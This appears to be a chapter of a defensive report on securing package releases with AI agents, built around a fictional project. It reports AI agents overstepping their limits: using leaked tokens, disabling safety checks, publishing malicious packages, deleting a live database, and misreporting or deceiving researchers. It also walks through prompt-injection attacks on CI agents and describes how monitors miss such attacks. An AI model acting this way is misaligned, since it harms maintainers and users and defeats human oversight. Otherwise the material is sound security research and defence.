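The approval rate alone can't show whether reviewers read the requests. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them and a person who never reads anything approves 100%. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposed, which suggests they pay more attention to plans. But they may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, not because they saw a danger.

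The study by Yu and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. The 400 reviewers' approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Their comments on specific lines fell by 22% from the first tenth of their reviews to the last. Over roughly the same period, the approval rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient with everyone. Yu and colleagues consider whether the agents had earned more trust, the reviewers had too much work, or the reviewers had got into the habit of approving. They favour habit, because they would expect a reviewer whose trust was justified to keep inspecting just as closely. That is plausible, but comments are a poor measure of inspection, because a careful reviewer also leaves fewer comments when there are fewer mistakes. The study didn't measure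 whether the agents' code had improved.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of developers said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. The share for each type ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action this way, and the difference from other developers was not statistically significant. Someone who reads every line of code that Marta's agent writes may still let it run a command unread. Developers who had heard of a security incident were more likely to approve actions without close review than those who hadn't. The sample isn't representative, and skipping close review can be sensible if the agent works on an isolated machine with nothing valuable on it.

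The most direct evidence of careless approval is an experiment that Anthropic commissioned with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command; approving it had no effect. Only 13.6% of the testers refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people probably do better at work. But low stakes can't easily explain the decline, because the stakes were the same throughout. Anthropic also had a reason to publicise the result, since it was introducing an automatic check to replace these requests.

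The automatic check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. Of the 116 it missed, the testers had refused only six. Requiring people to approve everything the check let through would therefore have raised the share caught to only 89.6%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and publishing a release to thousands of dependent programs is at least as serious.

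### What Joon can see in the queue

Approving a staged package has a clear advantage over approving an agent's command. The archive is already finished when it enters the queue, so Joon approves the same file that users will install. Releases of tidetable are also rare, and he knows when to expect them, so he will probably be more attentive than a tester facing a fiftieth request.

Besides the archive and its tag, npm shows him the package's name, version, publisher and digest. He can use these to check that he and Marta planned this version and that it will get the right tag. He can also compare the files with those of the previous release for anything unexpected, and run the archive on an isolated machine if he has the time.

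He can't tell from these details whether the archive came from the commit that Marta reviewed, what the agent read while preparing it, or which commands it ran. The digest on his phone lets him check the archive only if he has another digest to compare it with.

Approving packages in a batch gives the approver less exact control over what is released. npm processes each package in a batch separately, and if one fails, it doesn't withdraw the others. Someone who approved ten packages because they worked together may therefore release only nine of them, a combination that nobody approved or tested.

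For a single package like tidetable, a good check could be short. Marta approves a commit, and someone outside the pipeline rebuilds it and sends Joon the digest by a route the agent can't alter. Joon compares that digest with the one in npm's queue and rejects the release if they differ. He doesn't need to read any code as long as Marta has read it properly, so he can do this on his phone at night.

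## Pipeline agents that read text from outsiders

Joon's comparison of digests protects users only if every release of tidetable has to go through him, and an outsider who can steer an agent in the pipeline may find a way around him. The sixth premise is that the software running the pipeline follows only its operator's instructions. Attackers can make this premise false with prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read it and treat it as an instruction.

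### The confused deputy

The underlying problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. The staff had given a compiler permission to write to files in its own directory so that it could save usage statistics. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The file with the company's billing records was in the same directory, and one customer gave its name. The customer didn't have permission to change the billing records, but the compiler did, so it overwrote them with debugging output.

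Hardy called the compiler a confused deputy because it held authority from two sources, the company and the customer, and couldn't specify which one it was using. Checking file names wouldn't have solved this, because some customers might have had good reason to write to that directory, and the staff would have had to update the check whenever they added a sensitive file.

Hardy solved this with capabilities. A capability identifies a file and grants permission to use it. The customer gives the compiler a capability for the output file. A customer who doesn't have a capability for the billing records can't pass one on.

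### Why an agent fits the description

Suppose Marta and Joon add an agent that sorts tidetable's issues, and let it run commands so that it can investigate bug reports. The agent acts with their authority and can use any credentials it can reach, but anyone with a GitHub account can write the text it reads. If a stranger's bug report contains instructions for the agent and the agent follows them, it uses the maintainers' authority for someone who has no authority over the project.

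The agent is easier to misdirect than Hardy's compiler, which kept file names separate from its own program. A language model receives the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's words together as text, and bases its actions on all of it. Marta could add a sentence telling the agent to ignore any instructions in issues, but the same model would have to interpret that sentence alongside the stranger's words.

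A fixed script can be a confused deputy too. Hardy's compiler was a fixed program, and TanStack's workflow ran strangers' code with the project's privileges. But a script is at risk only where its author let outside text choose a target or run as code, and a reviewer can look for those places. If a script adds the label "bug" to every issue with "error" in its title, the worst a stranger can do is cause an issue to be mislabeled. With an agent, a stranger's text may influence anything the agent is allowed to do.

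Capabilities would still help. If the agent can only label the issue it is reading, a stranger can trick it into choosing a bad label but can't get it to publish a release.

### Cline's issue-sorting agent

On 21 December 2025, Cline, the maker of a coding assistant, added an agent based on Claude to sort the issues in its public GitHub repository. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), any GitHub user could start the agent by opening an issue, and the agent could run commands.

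The agent's workflow could only read the repository and write to issues, and it had no publishing credentials. But it shared a cache with the workflow that published Cline's nightly test releases. Anyone who controlled the agent could plant files in the cache, and the nightly workflow would load them while it had access to Cline's publishing credentials. TanStack's attackers exploited the same weakness three months after the Cline incident.

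Adnan Khan, the researcher who later urged npm's users to turn on staged publishing, found the weakness within days. Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) reports that the agent followed a planted instruction in every test on a copy of the repository. Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried three more times to reach the company, but received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February. Cline removed the vulnerable workflows within 30 minutes and began replacing its credentials.

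The next day, someone anonymously emailed Khan claiming to have working credentials for publishing Cline's software, and Khan passed this on to Cline. On 11 February, Cline replied that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens and found no unauthorised releases. But it had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. Its staff had seen no active tokens on npm's token page for the organisation, but that page didn't list the exposed one.

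At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used the token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. According to OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), which reproduces Cline's advisory, the only change was an added step that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated and legitimate program. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, so it had been available for about eight hours. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* includes a report that the security company StepSecurity's monitor had flagged the release 14 minutes after publication, so most of those eight hours passed after someone outside Cline had detected the problem.

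The Hacker News (2026) gives StepSecurity's estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. It also quotes a researcher at the security company Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and its background service didn't start. Cline says its code editor extensions, which have far more users, were never affected. Willison (2026) notes that the attacker did nothing more dangerous than install OpenClaw. But the attacker could have used the same token to put malware on those 4,000 machines.

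### What Cline confirmed and what others inferred

Cline confirmed that outsiders could manipulate the agent, that this opened a route to the publishing credentials, and that someone used the exposed token on 17 February. In its postmortem, Cline describes the route as one an attacker could have used, but doesn't say that whoever published version 2.3.0 got the token that way.

Researchers inferred that the attacker got in through the agent. Khan found nightly release runs from 31 January to 3 February that had failed in an unusual way, which suggested cache tampering. Khan called the agent the most obvious way in but said it was unclear whether the intruder had used it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a reconstruction from public GitHub records, lists an issue, opened on 28 January, that contained a planted instruction. The Hacker News treats the whole sequence as established,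 while the AI Incident Database says only that the attacker "reportedly" used this route.

The inference is probably correct. The suspicious issue came three days before the first strange failure, and the anonymous email came a week after the last one. But none of these accounts includes a record of the theft, so the Cline case is strong evidence of a vulnerability and somewhat weaker evidence that someone exploited it through the agent.

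### Why test credentials could publish real releases

Cline required a maintainer's approval for its production releases, and told Khan that this had reduced its exposure. The nightly releases were only for testing, so losing their credentials might seem less serious. But those credentials could publish production releases too, for different reasons in different places:

- The two stores for editor extensions, the VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension. Cline published its test and production extensions under the same identity.
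- npm can limit a token to one package, but Cline published test and production versions of its command-line tool in the same package.

A thief with the nightly credentials could therefore publish any release and bypass the approval step, which existed only in Cline's own production workflow. Khan advised Cline to publish test releases under separate package names and a separate publisher identity. The registry would then reject production releases made with a test credential. The same risk applies to any project that guards its production workflow more closely than its test workflow, because the registry may not distinguish between the two.

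Cline also removed caches from the workflows that handle release credentials, and its advisory says it now publishes to npm with short-lived identities. StepSecurity found that legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline with provenance, whereas the unauthorised release, version 2.3.0, came from a user account without it. An installer that required provenance would have rejected that version.

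### How many pipelines run such agents

In September 2026, a search of GitHub's public code found about 30,300 workflow files that referred to Anthropic's component for running Claude, 2,200 that referred to OpenAI's for Codex and 1,600 that referred to Google's for Gemini. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) cites these figures as evidence that such agents are in wide use. The figures leave out private repositories and don't show how many of the workflows still run, accept text from strangers or have access to anything valuable.

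In *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many workflows an outsider could manipulate. They started with 1,035 reusable workflow components, nearly all from the "AI-assisted" category of GitHub's marketplace. Excluding forks (copies of other projects), they found 13,392 public workflows that used these components, in 10,792 repositories. Only 160 of the 1,033 components they could analyse ran an agent, although they call these workflows agentic. Another 572 used a language model in a more limited way, usually to return text, and 301 didn't use one.

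The analysis program traced outsiders' text from issues, comments and proposed changes into a model's prompt, and traced the model's answer into later steps. In 881 workflows, this text could reach an agent or affect a step that changes something. An effective check on who could start the workflow protected 362 of them, and the program reported the other 519 as vulnerable.

The researchers then reviewed all 519 by hand and confirmed 496 as exploitable under their threat model. The attacker in this model can open issues, comment and propose changes, but can't edit the workflow, the project's settings or its secrets.

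### What the 496 cases do and don't measure

The 496 confirmed cases make up 95.6% of the program's warnings and 3.7% of the workflows examined. The program's warnings were therefore usually right. Neither figure is an estimate for build pipelines in general, because the sample contained only public GitHub workflows that used a component on the researchers' list.

Even within the sample, 3.7% could be too high or too low. The researchers confirmed cases by reading the workflows, and they concede that missing secrets or failed runs could make some of them hard to exploit. The program also missed some real weaknesses, since 13 of the 400 warnings the researchers checked that only other tools had given were correct. Because the program follows text that the workflow itself puts into the prompt, it would probably miss an agent that looks up the issue on its own.

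The cases also aren't independent. Of the 519 workflows reported, 93 had copied an outdated version of one GitHub template.

The consequences also vary widely. In 391 cases an attacker could change something on GitHub, which might mean only adding a wrong label. In 307 an attacker could get commands or tools to run. The study doesn't count how many workflows could reach a publishing credential, the risk that matters most to the software's users.

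In 419 of the 496 cases, a later step acted on the model's answer. An agent acted directly on a stranger's text in 103 cases, 26 of which are also among the 419. One of Google's official example workflows had a model choose labels for a list of issues, and a script then applied them to whichever issue numbers the model returned. The script checked the labels but not the numbers, so a stranger's text could lead it to relabel an unrelated issue. This is almost exactly what happened with Hardy's billing file, where an outsider chose what a program used its authority on.

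The rate of confirmed cases varied widely between components. GitHub's ai-inference, which sends text to a model and returns its answer, appeared in 795 workflows and accounted for 393 of the confirmed cases, or about half of its uses. Anthropic's component appeared in 5,212 workflows and accounted for 13. Anthropic's component lets a project restrict who can start the agent, while ai-inference doesn't. The comparison is imperfect because the components do different jobs, but a component effectively protected 335 of the 881 workflows, while a check in the workflow itself protected only 56. Safe defaults in a few popular components would probably protect more workflows than advice to thousands of maintainers.

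### GitInject's tests on live workflows

GitInject, first released in June 2026, tested whether attacks on pipeline agents work. Isbarov and colleagues created temporary GitHub repositories, installed workflows for agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and submitted malicious issues and proposed changes as an outsider would. Where possible, a program then checked the repository to see whether the attack had succeeded.

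Simulated tests missed most of the attacks that worked in real workflows. The researchers ran 69 comparable cases through three existing test systems that only simulate an agent's tools. Of the 14 attacks that worked on GitHub, the best simulator predicted four and the other two predicted none, because they didn't reproduce the files and settings on a real runner.

The study had eleven named attacks. It counts 23 combinations of an attack and a workflow, of which 15 succeeded with at least one model. Every provider's agent was vulnerable to at least one attack that the researchers rated as high severity:

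| Attacker's goal | Attempted | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Steal a credential | 10 | 5 |
| Make a reviewing agent overlook a security flaw | 6 | 5 |
| Find out about private repositories | 3 | 1 |
| Run up the owner's bill for the model | 4 | 4 |

The attacks on reviewing agents weaken the case for counting an agent as one of tidetable's approvers. The attacks only required the agent to fail to mention a flaw, and they needed no credential or command.

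Whether the models obeyed a malicious instruction depended heavily on how it arrived. Excluding the billing attacks, six of the nine models tested refused every malicious instruction in the text of an issue or a proposal. But coding agents also load a project's instruction files, and an outsider can supply one in a proposed change, as with Copilot's review instructions. Seven of the nine models obeyed instructions delivered this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 refused them, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model tested, obeyed.

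Newer models may do better, but Isbarov and colleagues think it unwise to count on that. An instruction file is useful because the agent follows it, and a model can't reliably tell that a file came from an outsider if the surrounding software presents it as the owners'.

The researchers ran each combination of attack, workflow and model only five times. On GitHub, all five runs of each combination had the same outcome, but five failures are consistent with an attack that works up to 43% of the time. The results for Google don't describe its default setup, because the researchers changed when its workflow runs so that secrets would be available during reviews of outsiders' changes. Google documents this option but warns about its security.

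### Which defences worked

The researchers then tried several defences against the nine attacks that arrive through proposed changes. They also ran five ordinary reviews to see what each defence would cost:

| Defence | Ordinary reviews that still worked (of 5) | Attacks that still succeeded (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave GitHub's token on the runner's disk | 5 | 6 |
| Limit the commands the agent can run | 4 | 5 |
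| Remove Markdown files, including instruction files, before the review | 4 | 3 |
| The three measures above together | 4 | 2 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All four measures together | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

The first measure requires only a one-line change, and Isbarov and colleagues recommend it even for projects without an agent. But it removes just one token and leaves others in place, such as the key to the model provider.

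Restricting the agent to trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because all nine came from outsiders. It would not protect against a malicious instruction file that a maintainer had already merged, and outside contributors would lose the automated review. GitHub can also hold an outsider's workflow run until a maintainer approves it, but if the maintainer approves a malicious run, the agent is as exposed as before.

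The table slightly understates the benefit of preventing the agent from merging. All nine attacks still count as successes because the agent can leak a credential or write a misleading review. But it can no longer merge the malicious change by itself, so a person gets another chance to notice it.

### Vendors' replies and current advice

Google replaced its example workflow after Wang and colleagues reported it, and added the need for access controls to its security guidelines. More than 100 other workflows had already adopted the example or a similar one. GitHub had fixed its template in late February 2026, but the 93 copies show that correcting a template doesn't update the projects that use it. OpenAI acknowledged a weakness in the workflow that labels issues for Codex, its coding agent. In November, Antipov reported in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента* (2026) that a prompt injection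 in the Codex pipeline had let an agent get past its sandbox and obtain GitHub tokens.

Of the 343 previously unreported weaknesses, Wang and colleagues prioritized 187 in projects that seemed to be in use. They couldn't find a private way to report 102 of these. They formally reported the other 85 and had received 26 responses when they wrote the paper, so Cline's silence in January was evidently not unusual. Of those responses, 24 accepted or fixed the weakness.

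Isbarov and colleagues disclosed their attacks to GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google before publishing them, so some of the attacks may no longer work.

The researchers broadly agree that maintainers should restrict who can start an agent, give it only the tools its job requires, and check its answers against a fixed list before a script acts on them. Khan adds that workflows with publishing credentials shouldn't use a cache at all, because saving a few minutes on a build isn't worth the risk.

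Wang and colleagues recommend giving the agent only an issue's number and letting it fetch the text with a restricted command. This keeps the outsider's text out of the maintainers' own prompt, but it is a weaker safeguard than it looks because the model still reads the text and may follow instructions in it.

The most effective defence in GitInject's tests is little use to an agent that sorts issues, because the agent has to read what strangers write. If Marta and Joon want such an agent for tidetable, they should let it read an issue and suggest labels from a fixed list, and have a script apply them to that issue only. The agent should share no cache, runner or credential with the release workflow. A stranger could still get an issue mislabelled, but Marta can correct that in a few seconds.

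## Agents that exceed their task without an attacker

Restricting what tidetable's agent reads protects it from strangers, but an agent can also depart from its operator's instructions without an attacker, which breaks the sixth premise. It may misunderstand an instruction, break a rule to finish its task, or pursue an aim that Marta and Joon don't share.

### Three routes to an unwanted release

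Suppose Marta tells the agent to get version 2.4.3 ready, meaning that it should queue the version for Joon's approval. The agent might take "ready" to mean available to users and publish the version directly. Anthropic calls this an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges how far its action will reach, for example by treating a shared resource as a test copy.

The agent might instead understand the instruction but run into an obstacle. If a test keeps failing, it could switch the test off. If it lacks permission to upload, it could use a token that someone left in a settings file. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour, and its internal incident log includes similar cases. One agent hit a login error and started searching for other tokens, and another retried a failed deployment with the safety check turned off.

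Third, the agent might have a goal that Marta doesn't share. If training had left it with a preference for its developer's products, for instance, it could add one to 2.4.3 and release the result.

In its article on its automatic permission check, Anthropic calls a model "misaligned" only if it has a goal of its own, and says it has not seen this in practice. Its later reports also use the word for recklessness while pursuing an assigned task, so a model described as "misaligned" in a developer's report did not necessarily have a goal of its own.

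All three releases would carry tidetable's valid signature, and their log entries would list the same workflow. They would differ in why the agent acted, and its own explanation may not be enough to establish that. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked real systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the systems were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. Its researchers then restarted the models from points in the original record, changed the evidence they saw, and checked whether they acted differently. Marta could run the same kind of test only if she had kept the agent's full record and could still run the same version of the model.

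Knowing the cause helps in choosing a fix. A clearer instruction might prevent a misunderstanding, but it won't do much to stop an agent that knows the rule and breaks it. The cause matters less for stopping the release itself, because a block on direct publishing works in all three cases.

### An agent that published to PyPI unasked

Claude Mythos 5, acting as an agent, published software on its own initiative during one of the security tests that Anthropic reported in July. The task was to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network, with the model's usual safeguards against hacking switched off. The model was told in its prompt that there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

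Without being asked to publish anything, the model registered a PyPI account and uploaded three versions of a malicious package, which 15 systems installed. It then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to enter a real security company's database.

The incident involved publishing, not signing, and the model used its own account, so it didn't misuse an existing project's release authority. That probably limited the harm, since few people had a reason to install an unknown package. An agent that did the same from tidetable's release job would be publishing under a trusted name, and a few thousand programs depend on that package.

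Anthropic's evidence suggests that the model was taking a forbidden shortcut, and the researchers found no sign of a goal beyond the exercise. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation. Clearer signs that it was not hardly changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous evidence. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5, the report on its testing, also describes occasional reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals. Measurements inside the model suggested that it recognised these actions as transgressive.

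Another incident looks more like a misunderstanding. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it shared the fictional target's name. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

Anthropic found four such incidents, covering seven runs. It searched roughly 481 million records of model activity and found no others of similar severity. These counts don't give a useful rate for build pipelines, because the first pass flagged only 9.2 million of the records for signs of internet access, and the models involved had been told to attack something.

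In a simulated repeat of the test, which involved a very unusual situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. In every case, the newer models first stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so it's hard to know what they would do on a real system.

Anthropic admits that its testing before release gave no warning of behaviour this serious. The company has since added tests for this behaviour, removed training exercises that encouraged it, and commissioned METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes its wider response.

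### The UK institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found similar behaviour in July. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking challenge with seven models. It had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions beyond the scope of the test.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 proposed malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

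Nine in 43 is about 21%, but that isn't a reliable estimate of how likely any one agent is to overstep. The runs weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Some prompts also wrongly led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge within the rules, though agents overstepped in some runs where they had the instructions they needed.

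The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of its security alert. It is now restricting internet access in these tests and adding monitoring that can block an action as it happens.

### What monitoring finds in ordinary work

The most relevant evidence for a build pipeline comes from AI developers monitoring their own staff's use of agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports that during such monitoring the model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, in some cases by overstating what the user had authorised. Very rarely, it started other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and all were attempts to finish the user's task.

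A completion is one output from the model, and an agent may need hundreds for a single job. If the rate were the full 0.01% and tidetable's agent used 200 completions per release, the chance of at least one such case would be 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰, or about 2%. The real chance could be lower, because 0.01% is a ceiling and the cases may cluster in a few difficult jobs. It could also be higher, because monitoring may miss some cases.

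The same system card traces one bad habit, guessing credentials, to training exercises that had accidentally rewarded it. Related cheating then appeared in exercises that the model hadn't trained on. Anthropic checked all the exercises of that type and removed the faulty ones from later training runs. In Anthropic's behavioural tests, Mythos 5.1 was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, though less so than Mythos 5. It was also more likely than Opus 5 to accept claims of authorisation that it couldn't verify, which is risky in an agent that might be told Joon has already approved a release.

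There is much less evidence of agents pursuing their own aims. In the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company. They confirmed no case of sabotage, but two of the four were versions of Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, which are now several generations old. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 also found no overtly malicious actions. However, Anthropic's tests suggested that the model may be harder to monitor than earlier ones, so this result is less reassuring than it would have been for those models.

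Good test results are also becoming harder to interpret. Anthropic released its latest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. According to their system card, in 43% of the records from one set of behavioural tests, measurements inside Mythos 5.2 suggested that it treated the situation as a test and let this affect a choice. The figure for Mythos 5.1 was 35%. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) highlights the 43% figure and criticises the card for hardly estimating how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, Marta can't tell how far the test results apply to a real release job.

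### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Earlier in 2026, agents that OpenAI had created broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Seetharaman, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks to strengthen its defences. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

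For GPT-6 Astra, released in September, OpenAI introduced stricter isolation, monitoring of the model's full actions and reasoning, and alignment tests that a model must pass before staff can use it. But a note added to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures doesn't show that the model is reliable in other settings. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that OpenAI describes the model as much harder to monitor than its predecessors.

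The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, didn't pass internal tests, and OpenAI shelved it, as the Wall Street Journal and then Reuters reported in late September. According to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026), OpenAI had planned to launch it in ChatGPT and Codex in October to do more complex work with less human help.

*'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, as saying that GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) adds that the model tried to deceive researchers. These are press accounts of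 internal tests, and the results can't be compared with Anthropic's rates.

The two weaknesses are worse together. If tidetable's agent exceeds its instructions but reports this honestly, Marta can withdraw the release within minutes. If it also misreports its work, she may learn of the problem from a user.

OpenAI was right to hold the model back, and the decision shows that testing can catch such behaviour before release. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

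### Damage done with valid credentials

Some agents have caused damage without bypassing any login, because a person had already given them access. Anthropic's incident log includes an agent that misinterpreted an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work) from a shared code repository. Another agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. The company's account doesn't include the frequency of such incidents.

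In a more serious accident in July 2025, Replit's software-building agent deleted the live database of a customer, the investor Jason Lemkin, who had told it not to make any changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Lemkin recovered the data, although the agent had told him this was impossible. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent working on one couldn't damage the other. That is a better remedy than stronger wording, because Lemkin's instruction was already clear.

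Anthropic's main response was an automatic check on agents' actions. The check caught 89% of the dangerous commands planted in an experiment with paid testers. It did somewhat worse in an earlier test on 52 real overeager actions, missing 17% of them, though with so few examples the true miss rate could easily be 10% or 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. In one case, a user had asked an agent to clean up a proposed change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

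An automatic check on tidetable's releases could make the same error with Marta's request to get 2.4.3 ready. Requiring Joon's approval at the registry would be safer, because the release would then not depend on how software interprets Marta's request.

### People make these mistakes too

People also misread instructions, skip failing tests and borrow passwords. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and no AI agent was to blame. The damage was so large because so many computers accepted the company's updates automatically.

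There is no good evidence that agents overstep more often than engineers do. Anthropic's figure of under 0.01% is a share of an agent's completions, and there seems to be no matching figure for engineers. To find out which is safer on average, someone would have to give people and agents the same release work with the same permissions and count the violations per release.

Speed is a clearer difference, because an agent can try one route after another without getting tired or stopping to ask a colleague. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and a person who kept hitting obstacles for that long would probably have told someone.

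Agents that share a model may also all misread the same phrase on the same day, even in unrelated projects, which engineers at different companies are less likely to do. But an agent's mistakes are easier to study, because researchers can run it hundreds of times to find the cause of a failure, which they can't do with an engineer. A corrected model can then reach every project that uses it.

People are easier to hold accountable than agents. An engineer who publishes the wrong version can explain what happened, and has a job and a reputation to lose. Mythos 5 gave inconsistent answers when researchers asked about the harm it might have caused, and was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers. If tidetable's agent publishes 2.4.3 by mistake, the ferry company will hold Marta and Joon responsible, since they gave the agent the power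 to publish.

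## Keeping release authority separate from the agent

Marta and Joon can get most of the help an agent can offer with a release without giving it the power to publish. The agent can write and propose a fix, while other programs and people control whether the fix reaches users.

In *From Assistance to Agency*, Barnes (2026) distinguishes two kinds of authority over a pipeline. Data-plane authority covers local work, such as writing a patch or rerunning a test. Control-plane authority covers the pipeline's configuration, deployment policies and approval gates. Any agent that writes patches may propose a bad release, and one that can also change the approval gates can remove the checks that would have stopped it. According to Barnes, current systems mostly give agents data-plane authority, and their safety comes from the controls around the agent rather than from the agent itself.

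### Separate identities

A project can enforce this distinction by giving different identities to the programs that propose, build and publish. For tidetable, they could be:

- **Proposing.** The agent can read the repository and submit a change. It can't merge the change or obtain a publishing credential.
- **Building.** A fixed workflow turns an approved commit into an archive with provenance. It can't publish the archive.
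- **Publishing.** A job that runs none of tidetable's code uploads the signed archive to npm's queue. It can't approve the archive.

Separate identities achieve little if the agent can start the other jobs. On GitHub, anyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows by default. GitHub's *Workflow execution protections* describes one rule that lets an account contribute code without running workflows and another that lets only maintainers start a workflow manually. Tidetable needs both rules if the agent's account has write access.

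### Requests in place of actions

GitHub Agentic Workflows, which lets developers describe an agent's job in prose, already separates proposing from acting. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that its designers assumed an agent would try to read and change things it shouldn't. The agent therefore runs in a container without passwords or tokens. A separate program holds the credential for the agent's language model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. Another program does the same for outside tools, and a firewall limits which internet addresses the agent can reach.

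The agent can read from GitHub but can't write to it. To open a pull request, it submits a request with fixed fields. After the agent finishes, a second job with write permission checks the request, removes any secrets from the text, and enforces limits such as three pull requests per run. GitHub says this means that even a fully compromised agent can't directly modify the repository. The agent can still do so indirectly, because the second job will carry out a harmful request that its rules allow.

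GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes extra checks for code changes. The second job applies the agent's patch to a new branch and opens a draft pull request. By default, a patch can change at most 100 files. In May 2026, the system also refused patches to workflow files, dependency lists and agents' instruction files, unless the project chose another policy. Otherwise, an agent could use these files to add a malicious component or rewrite its own rules.

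Marta still has to check that the tests ran on the commit she approves. If someone changed the main branch while the agent was working, the second job combines the patch with the newer code, so the result may differ from what the agent tested. Pull requests created this way also don't start the project's automated tests by default.

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* argues that the alternatives are worse because banning agents from all changes limits them to giving advice, manually approving every action creates a bottleneck, and granting broad permissions is too risky. This is a good argument for automating labels and comments, where mistakes do little harm. It is weaker for releases because tidetable has only about a dozen a year, so a person can approve each one.

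### Settings that give the authority back

How much this protects a project depends on which requests it allows. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* lists several that could bring an agent close to release authority:

- Merging a pull request once it meets set conditions, a feature that is still experimental.
- Submitting reviews. Unless the project restricts them, these can include approvals. GitHub recommends allowing only comments.
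- Starting other workflows from a list that the project has chosen.
- Passing data to a custom job, which may hold whatever credentials the project gives it.

The built-in request for releases is much safer, because it only edits the description of a release that already exists.

Suppose Marta lets the agent merge its own changes, and tidetable's release workflow publishes directly after every merge. The agent then has release authority, even though it holds no credential and has no permission with "release" in its name. To notice this, Marta would have to trace everything each permitted request can trigger.

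### A signing service with a policy

Tidetable's signing service currently signs any file that the release job submits. A stricter service would sign an archive only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The provenance has a valid signature from a builder on the maintainers' list, and that builder meets SLSA level 3.
2. The provenance names tidetable's repository, its release workflow and a commit that both maintainers approved.
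3. The archive's digest matches the one in the provenance and the one from an outside rebuild.
4. The maintainers planned this version number, and the service hasn't signed another archive under it.

The service should refuse to sign if any of this evidence is missing. Changing the signing conditions should require both maintainers, and the agent should have no access to those conditions.

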